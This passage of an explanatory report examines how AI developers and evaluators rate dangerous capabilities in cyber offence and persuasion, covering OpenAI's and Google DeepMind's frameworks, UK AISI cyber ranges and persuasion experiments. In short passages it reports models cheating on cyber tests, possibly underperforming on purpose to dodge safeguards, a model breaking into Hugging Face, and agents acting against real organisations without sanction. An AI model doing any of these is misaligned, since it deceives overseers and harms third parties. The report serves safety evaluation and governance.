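The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and company leaders decide. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had to apply the safeguards for a High model, which are security controls for the weights and protection against misuse before release. The uncertainty remained, but it no longer affected which safeguards were required.

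OpenAI has since followed the same approach in cybersecurity, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August 2026 it also used the words "cannot rule out" about Astra, but Help Net Security reported that the company had not yet classified that model as Critical, even though it was already restricting work on it.

### The burden of proof

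A "cannot rule out" rule requires the developer to show that a model is below a threshold, whereas an ordinary rule treats the model as below it until someone shows that it has crossed. Google DeepMind uses a "cannot rule out" rule for its tracked level for evading oversight. A model reaches that level when, given its abilities and without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model will significantly undermine human control.

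Reversing the burden makes sense when a missed danger costs much more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *L* the expected loss if it is and the developer does nothing, and *c* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth their cost when

*p* > *c* / *L*.

If, hypothetically, the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 2%, rather than wait until it exceeds 50%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the cut-off would be 4%.

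This rule makes the rating less informative. A precautionary High might reflect a 3% or a 90% chance that the model is over the threshold. A developer could avoid the confusion by always marking precautionary ratings as such and publishing a rough probability with them.

The rule can also fail if the testing is weak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on capability, whereas ruling out a danger requires an upper bound. Testers can get an upper bound by adding a safety buffer to the score. For example, a model might score 60 when the danger level is 75. If better elicitation might add 20 points, the true figure could be 80, so testers can't rule out the danger level, even though the model would seem safe without the buffer.

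OpenAI's framework mentions no such buffer for ordinary tests, though it suggests using a conservative upper bound if a model may be underperforming on purpose. Google DeepMind's framework explicitly refers to a safety buffer and warns that outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out a capability than the company did in its tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does, so it also accepts Google's own rate of progress as evidence.

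### Five weaknesses in the thresholds

Jackson and colleagues find that the cyber thresholds focus too much on novel threats, work as yes-or-no cut-offs, use vague qualifiers, lack baselines and have unclear scope. The companies' own wording contains examples, and several of the problems also affect thresholds in other domains.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all mention the discovery of new software flaws, but much cybercrime does not require it. Jackson and colleagues describe a person with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. The agent used familiar techniques, scanning for ways into networks and stealing passwords.

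Developers can reply that their frameworks are meant for much larger harms. If all 17 victims had paid the maximum, the ransoms would have totaled $8.5 million, and it would take nearly 12,000 such campaigns to reach $100 billion. But AI makes it cheaper to run many campaigns at once. OpenAI's High level covers this, since a model can reach it by removing the bottlenecks to familiar attacks. The criticism is stronger for thresholds that depend on discovering something new.

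A yes-or-no cut-off doesn't show how close a model is to crossing it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and tracked levels partly address this by adding a step before the critical level. Jackson and colleagues want to go further and replace fixed levels with estimated probabilities of harm.

Words such as "meaningful", "substantial" and "reasonably hardened" leave much to the assessor's judgment. OpenAI's biology threshold requires meaningful help to novices, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the necessary basic training, the threshold could mean 100 potential attackers or a million.

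Baselines are missing or inconsistent. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biology but gives no baseline for the "existing bottlenecks" in its cyber threshold, so it is unclear whether a bottleneck that an earlier model removed still counts. Amazon measures uplift against the research and tools that are public at the time. That baseline rises as open-weight models improve, so a new Amazon model could stay below the threshold even if it is more capable than one that would have crossed it a year earlier.

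A threshold's scope is unclear when it doesn't specify who is using the model or what resources they have. Google DeepMind's weapons level refers to people with low to medium resources, but its cyber level doesn't specify an attacker. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and Microsoft's refers to someone with low to medium skill. A model that helps only experts might therefore cross Google DeepMind's cyber threshold but not Amazon's or Microsoft's.

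### The case for few levels and judgement

Developers have good reasons not to add more levels. A company that would apply the same safeguards at levels 3 and 4 gains nothing by determining which one a model has reached. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies its two levels on the grounds that each corresponds to a specific commitment. Extra levels would help outsiders follow progress, but the tests often aren't precise enough to distinguish them.

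Fixed test scores also become less reliable over time. If a company promises to act when a model scores 80% on a certain test, a model that has seen the answers in training will trigger the safeguards unnecessarily, while one that recognises the test and underperforms will avoid triggering them. Developers can account for such problems only if they are free to depart from the score. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. It also leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches the relevant capability level, since it can't always predict what will work on future models.

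The precautionary ratings are the best evidence for this approach, since a rule requiring proof would have left ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex below High. But the freedom to use judgment also lets a company explain away an alarming result, which is much harder for outsiders to detect because no new safeguards appear.

A company can define a threshold precisely and still rely on expert judgement. It could state how many novices a model would have to help, what training they would have, and what baseline the help would be measured against, then let experts decide whether the evidence meets that description. The experts would have less discretion over what the threshold means, but they would not have to trust a single test. None of the developers' arguments for flexibility justifies leaving out the baseline.

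### Companies that rate themselves

The developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides what the results show and faces the consequences of a high rating. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its ratings. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored that promise, and the 2025 version provides for outside review only when OpenAI considers it warranted. The commentary describes the new wording as weaker but more honest. It also expresses doubt that the Safety Advisory Group or the board could stop OpenAI's leaders if it disagreed with them.

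Some frameworks also let companies relax their rules in response to competition. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the danger. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind may count the existence of similarly capable, poorly protected models in favour of a release, but its framework doesn't require a public announcement or stronger safeguards than the rival's.

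In August 2026 OpenAI went further and announced that it was rewriting the whole Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the framework, which mostly dates from 2023, unsuited to the systems it now builds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a wider tightening, not only as a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

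One of OpenAI's new measures applies to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not the model reaches High or Critical. It requires continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed. Using an existing model as the reference point makes the rule quick to apply, although OpenAI still has to decide which models are as capable as Sol.

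Safeguards that depend on a model reaching a certain capability level can fail to switch on if the developer underestimates the model. In the same article, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Astra was already close to the top of the old scale when the announcement came. Two weeks later, before replacing the definitions, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, which counts against the suspicion that it was changing the scale to avoid that rating. OpenAI still released the model, having decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

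Responsibility for the ratings is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Under the 2023 framework, this team ran the evaluations and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

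According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate domains, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists. Splitting the work could bring the raters closer to the specialists in each field, but it could also leave nobody with a full view of a model that is moderately dangerous in several domains at once.

The law only partly limits a company's freedom to rewrite its safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and give reasons for it. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law, so the requirement may not cover the Preparedness Framework, which defines the High and Critical capability levels.

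OpenAI does not appear to have released its rewritten Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026, when it published its account of how it manages risk. On 29 September it published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning and said it was working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Those guidelines don't cover the use of models inside or outside the company, and OpenAI didn't describe the planned framework as the new Preparedness Framework. Until a replacement appears, the April 2025 definitions of High and Critical are the latest that outsiders can hold the company to.

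## Rating cyber capabilities

Cyber capabilities are easier to grade than most dangerous capabilities because testers can check success automatically. They hide a short piece of text, known as a flag, on a computer that the model has no permission to read. A model that returns the text has either broken in or cheated. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Still, testers can repeat the real activity as often as they like on their own machines, whereas in biology they must rely on proxies.

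Experts can also rank cyber tasks by difficulty. People have worked in computer security for decades, so experts can estimate how much experience a task requires or how many hours it would take. UK AISI rates models by the experience a task requires, the number of steps they complete in a long attack, and the length of task they can finish. RAND's scale instead ranks attackers by their resources.

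### Task levels from beginner to expert

UK AISI's short tasks each test a narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The institute sorts them by the experience a person would typically need. UK AISI uses 70 of its 96 tasks for comparisons over time:

| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical training but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
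| Apprentice | Someone with about 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

A model tries each task several times, and the institute reports its average success rate at each level. It doesn't turn these rates into a single rating, so two models with very different success rates could both be described as having reached expert level. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks. A required success rate, as in Irregular's method for deriving levels, would remove the ambiguity.

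The definitions of the labels have also changed. In its December 2025 trends report, UK AISI described apprentice level as less than one year of experience, but by July 2026 it was using one to three years. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. Readers need to know which definition applies to judge how impressive that increase is.

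Predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Irregular sorted 226 challenges on real software and hardware into four groups, from Easy to Elite. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so that group was the hardest for both, but the Medium challenges seem to have been harder for Astra than the Hard ones.

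### Steps completed on a cyber range

A real attack on a company takes many steps in sequence, and failing at one can end the attack. UK AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can complete such sequences. "The Last Ones", the 32-step range on which Kimi K3 succeeded once, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and tries to gain control of all of it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system.

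The score is the number of steps completed, averaged over several attempts. UK AISI also counts the attempts that reach the end:

| Model | When UK AISI reported it | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

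The first version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones". It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time. On "Cooling Tower" it got stuck on the office computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

The rise from three completions to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The three completions of "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, are better evidence that the newer version is stronger. Since both versions have the same name, a rating should identify which version the testers used.

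Models have improved further since then. In results UK AISI published in July, GPT-5.6 Sol did best on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

A step count is an imprecise measure of progress through an attack because some steps take longer than others. The paper on the ranges, as quoted by thinkingaides in *Security Jujitsu*, estimates that the whole attack takes a human 14 hours, while UK AISI usually gives 20. It estimates that the best run by Opus 4.6 covered about 6 of the 14 hours, or 43%, but in the institute's April results the model completed half of the steps on average. The later steps therefore probably take people longer than the early ones. The difference between the 14-hour and 20-hour totals also shows how uncertain the human estimate is.

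A model's score depends heavily on how long the testers let it work. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on both ranges, performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used, and the researchers saw no plateau. Roughly,

steps completed = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *a* and *b* differ from model to model. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens gains a model four steps, going from 10 million to 100 million should gain it about four more. UK AISI stops at 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money doesn't have to.

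Evaluators also can't tell from the step count why a model stopped. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. Better supporting software might fix the second problem quickly, so two models that stop at the same step may not be equally far from finishing.

### The length of task a model can complete

UK AISI's third scale is the cyber time horizon. It is the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how the institute measures it:

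1. Assign each short task a human completion time. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
2. Let each model try the tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. Estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.
4. Fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means it should succeed in 80% of attempts at tasks that resemble the institute's and take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

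If the horizon is *h*₀ now and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it will be

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Part of the drop comes from leaving out the slower early years. The chart behind the first estimate begins in early 2023, while the second estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared.

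The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, although software development is a broader skill.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute could not determine by how much, because measuring a model's horizon requires tasks that the model often fails, and the institute had almost none left. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after the testers removed the token limit.

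Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon, but the limit also makes the horizon understate what they can do. In a later post, UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast progress appears to be as well as how capable the models look. Reports of a doubling time should therefore always include the token limit and the success rate.

### Attackers ranked by their resources

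RAND's scale rates attackers, not models. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND described five classes of "operational capacity". An assessor places an operation in a class by comparing it with a reference team:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate | 10 | Months | $1 million |
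| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND's security levels correspond to these classes, so level 3 should stop attackers up to class 3. The classes are ordinal, and the attacker's budget grows tenfold between some neighbouring classes and a hundredfold between others.

An assessor rates an AI model on this scale by working out how far it raises its user. If a lone professional with a model can carry out an operation that used to take a ten-person syndicate, the model has raised that user from class 2 to class 3 for that kind of operation. Further rises are harder, because a model can replace skilled labour but can't supply a state's legal protection, spies or control of telephone networks.

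Developers' thresholds cover only part of this range. The Frontier Model Forum finds that they mostly concern help for people with little expertise and attacks that AI carries out by itself from start to finish. They generally don't cover what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do with a model, though Microsoft's Critical level does include help for expert attackers with ample resources.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a different approach in 2025. They divide an attack into stages, find the ones that require the most time, money or skill, and test whether AI reduces those requirements. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, identified seven typical kinds of attack, and wrote 50 challenges covering different stages.

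How much a model helps an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it helps with. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work, with 60 for stage A, 30 for stage B and 10 for stage C. A model that does nine tenths of stage C saves only 9 hours, while one that does half of stage A saves 30, even though the second looks less impressive on a test. If only a few experts can do stage A, helping with it also increases the number of possible attackers, which the hours saved don't measure. These estimates also go out of date, because once AI has greatly reduced the work in the longest stage, another stage becomes the main obstacle.

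### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's cyber levels combine several of these ideas. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to running cyber operations at scale. It can do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets (those with protections beyond the usual defaults) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

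Critical also has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry out the entire attack, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI has described High in different ways. Its post *Strengthening cyber resilience* includes models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, while its framework refers to automating operations. A model that helps a skilled intruder but can't work alone could be High under the first description but not the second. In the post, OpenAI also said it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

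The evidence that OpenAI published differed at each step from High to Critical:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Evidence published that day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Scores on three warning tests |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | No scores |
| 1 September | Declares Astra Critical | A benchmark result, a comparison on newer flaws, and two attacks supervised by experts |
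| 3 September | Releases Astra | A system card with more tests and outside results |

The February rating was a precaution, and in August OpenAI published even less evidence. It announced that evaluations from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had shown large advances, and that it had reached its conclusion the night before. Outsiders could not check this, but they learned of the possible danger before testing was complete because the company did not wait for results it could publish. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary".

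The September declaration differed because OpenAI now said it believed Astra met the threshold. Its first piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. This is weak evidence because the flaws were old enough to have been described in Astra's training data, and in one task Astra failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling another.

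To get around this problem, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised.

The attacks supervised by experts come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, along with standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. They watched for safety problems and checked the results but were not allowed to contribute ideas. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. When the experts discovered that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, they asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another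 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

The outside results are less clear-cut. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. Seven is a small sample, since a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge would fail all of them about 21% of the time.

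The definition of Critical requires success against "many hardened" systems, so these findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's. Test conditions may explain part of the difference, because Astra had web access in OpenAI's expert tests, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum notes that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify how many systems are "many".

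The published evidence shows that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in at least some well-protected software without expert guidance. Rating this capability Critical also requires a judgement about how many successes are enough. That judgement is reasonable for a company that wants to err on the side of caution, but another developer could choose High based on the same results.

It is also hard to measure how far apart the February and September ratings are. Recent models score so well on the contest puzzles and web-application test OpenAI used for High that it has retired them. The best comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High and tested alongside Astra. On a new set of 22 challenges modelled on OpenAI's isolation systems, Sol succeeded once and Astra ten times. On a test of analysing programs without their source code, in which each model had four tries, Sol solved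 68.7% of the challenges and Astra 99.2%, so this test also has little room left to measure improvement.

The Critical rating affected users immediately. OpenAI warned that its new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Defenders, detection and real targets

A common objection to cyber tests is that they are too easy. A real company may have staff who watch for intruders and software that blocks them, and its systems have no flaws planted for a model to find. UK AISI accepts much of this objection. As of July 2026, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access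 to.

The part of the objection about real targets is much weaker in 2026. Irregular's challenges use current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws, and OpenAI's experts used a real browser and operating system. UK AISI also tried several models on its own research platform. One of them, using less than £150 of computing, found a chain of five weaknesses that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

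Some models have attacked real targets without permission, including Hugging Face. Separately, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Tests on real products can still be easier than real attacks. In one of Irregular's browser tests, the testers had turned off a protection that ordinary users have, so Astra would have needed a second flaw to take over a normal browser. A model attacking a single product also doesn't have to find its way through an organisation's network.

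The objection is stronger for avoiding detection. Irregular tests this with a separate set of challenges, on which Astra's success rate was 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 51%. On long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. The detection set has only 22 challenges spread over three skills, but it measures the ability to avoid detection, which an undefended range does not.

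Results from one or two ranges may also not carry over to other networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes an automated system that builds ranges out of existing single-flaw exercises and checks that each can be completed. Its developers used it to produce 1,148 ranges with 287 attack routes, and found a substantial gap between models' ability to break into the first machines and their ability to continue through the rest of the network. A good start on a range is therefore weak evidence that a model could finish a long attack.

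Defenders of the tests have three replies. Many real victims are poorly protected, so an undefended range is a fair model of them. The tests also understate capability in some respects, since UK AISI uses simple supporting software and limits the computing power models can use. Models were still improving when they reached that limit. Finally, an easy test is useful for clearing a model, because a model that fails on an undefended network even with good elicitation will almost certainly fail on a defended one.

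The last reply worked well until April 2026, but it no longer helps with the best models because they pass these ranges. UK AISI said at the time that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it began developing ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Until it publishes results from them, nobody can infer from a completed range how a model would do against a good security team.

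How much a lack of active defenders in tests matters for a rating depends on what the threshold requires. An intruder in a company's network has to deal with its defenders, but someone looking for flaws in a browser can work on a private copy for weeks without a security team noticing. OpenAI's published tests include no network with active defenders. This does little to weaken its evidence for rating Astra Critical, which consists mainly of the second kind of work. It would be a serious gap if OpenAI had based the rating on the other condition for Critical, a complete attack on a hardened target.

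## Rating persuasion and manipulation

A model may shift someone's opinion a little, on one subject, for a few weeks, so persuasion tests have no clear mark of success like the hidden flag that shows a cyberattack has worked. Testers have to compare averages across large groups of people, and those averages depend on who the people are and what they discuss.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. AI did better on all ten, with a lead ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The lead was larger among people who started out more opposed, which may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

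Harm is also hard to grade, because it depends on reach. Changing one voter's mind about a tax does very little, unlike a browser flaw, which can let a single attacker do great damage. Large-scale harm requires a huge audience or a few very powerful targets, and tests of persuasiveness don't measure access to either.

### Persuasion, manipulation and willingness

Persuasion means changing people's beliefs or behaviour by communicating with them. Manipulation does this by bypassing their judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their fears. A good argument and a convincing lie can change opinions by the same amount, so a test that measures only the change can't distinguish between them.

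To measure persuasion, researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, assign them at random to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one, and ask again. To measure manipulation, they also have to examine the model's methods, for example by checking whether its claims are true, looking for pressure tactics, or finding out whether the target noticed what was happening.

Google DeepMind distinguishes efficacy (whether manipulation works) from propensity (how often a model resorts to it). Some tests measure only whether a model is willing to try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests this by asking one model to change the mind of another, which plays a person with a set degree of belief in a statement. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always tried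 to persuade when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory, but did so less often when it was clearly harmful.

### Four units for persuasive power

| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rank against people | More persuasive than a champion debater | How large the effect is |
| Change of opinion | Average agreement rises by 10 points on a 0–100 scale | Whether anyone will act differently |
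| Action taken | An extra 20 pence for charity, or a vote | Whether people would do the same when more is at stake |
| Cost per changed mind | $2 | How many people will listen |

Average changes in opinion are easy to misread. If average agreement rises by 5 points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved by 5 points, or one person in twenty may have gone from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Only the second case gives a campaign many new supporters.

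Opinions also don't reliably predict actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Votes are especially hard to study because ballots are secret, so researchers often have to ask people how they would vote.

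Cost per changed mind combines effect and price. Suppose a conversation with a model costs 10 cents and persuades 5 more people in every 100 to switch sides than a neutral conversation would. Then

cost per changed mind = $0.10 / 0.05 = $2.

Suppose a campaign sends a message to a million people. If 1% of them reply and have the conversation, the campaign spends $1,000 on conversations and changes 500 minds. If 10% do, it spends $10,000 and changes 5,000. Each changed mind costs $2 in both cases, although the campaign has ten times the influence in the second.

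### OpenAI's four levels and its "Medium" ratings

OpenAI included persuasion in its first safety framework, in December 2023, and anchored the levels to human persuaders:

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a random person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
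| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could be used to control states or extract secrets |

The levels are based on the idea that a model can produce anything up to its own standard at almost no cost. Poor articles are already plentiful, so more of them would change little, but skilled one-to-one conversation is scarce. However, the scale leaves a large gap between Medium, which describes an ordinary person, and High, which describes someone who can sway a nation. It has no level for a good professional such as a fundraiser or a trial lawyer.

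OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model's persuasiveness against thresholds the company set before testing. For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with professional writers' articles on political topics. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, and the model just crossed into Medium. For voice, conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, so OpenAI rated that mode Low.

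GPT-4.5 also received a Medium rating for persuasion, but on different evidence. In its system card for that model, OpenAI (2025) reported two games in which the target was another model, GPT-4o, instead of a person:

- **MakeMePay:** The tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a target who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model.
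- **MakeMeSay:** The tested model has to get the target to say a secret word, such as "exhausted", without the target working out what the word is. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research, an OpenAI research tool that was tested without its web browser.

Deep research collected the most money in MakeMePay, 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 often asked for just $2 or $3. If every payment it received had been $3, it would have collected less than 2% of the money, so the ranking depends on whether testers count payments or dollars. Success against GPT-4o also doesn't show how well the same tactics would work on people.

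OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that real persuasion risks go beyond writing persuasive text. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or the target's emotional dependence, which neither game tests. The company was already reconsidering its approach.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Two months later, in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI said it would handle the risks by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse.

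OpenAI didn't specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed. One likely candidate is the requirement that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can change their minds back. This argument is weaker for a close election, because the result stands for years even if voters soon regret it. Persuasion might also fail the requirement that tests closely track the potential for harm, since neither of the games used to test GPT-4.5 does so.

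In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI's own explanation does not go quite that far. The company still treats persuasion as a problem but handles it under other rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Under the updated framework, no level of persuasive ability triggers safeguards.

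By contrast, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current wording, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", leading to additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change considerably. It doesn't publish a list of the high-stakes contexts or a numerical threshold for "substantially".

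The two companies may disagree less than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It gives both as reasons against costly security for the model weights. OpenAI applies a similar consideration, through its "immediate or impossible to remedy" criterion, when deciding whether to track a capability at all.

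A company representative told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that Google had developed new evaluations for manipulation, including studies with human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study of this kind with three stages:

1. Recruit participants and record their attitudes.
2. Assign each person at random to a group without AI or to one of two groups that talk to a model, with explicit steering in one and non-explicit steering in the other.
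3. Record their attitudes again, give them a chance to act, survey them and explain the experiment.

The group without AI matches the threshold's baseline, which excludes generative AI. Giving people a chance to act also measures behavior, which the definition includes and a survey of opinions alone would not capture. The category also appears in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

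A December 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sketched another kind of threshold, based on cost-effectiveness. Such a threshold could detect a danger that comparisons of skill miss, because a model no more persuasive than an ordinary canvasser could still be dangerous if it cost a thousandth as much. Using the threshold would require an agreed price for human persuasion to compare against.

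### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiment on AI persuasion so far shows which changes to a model should prompt a new rating. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

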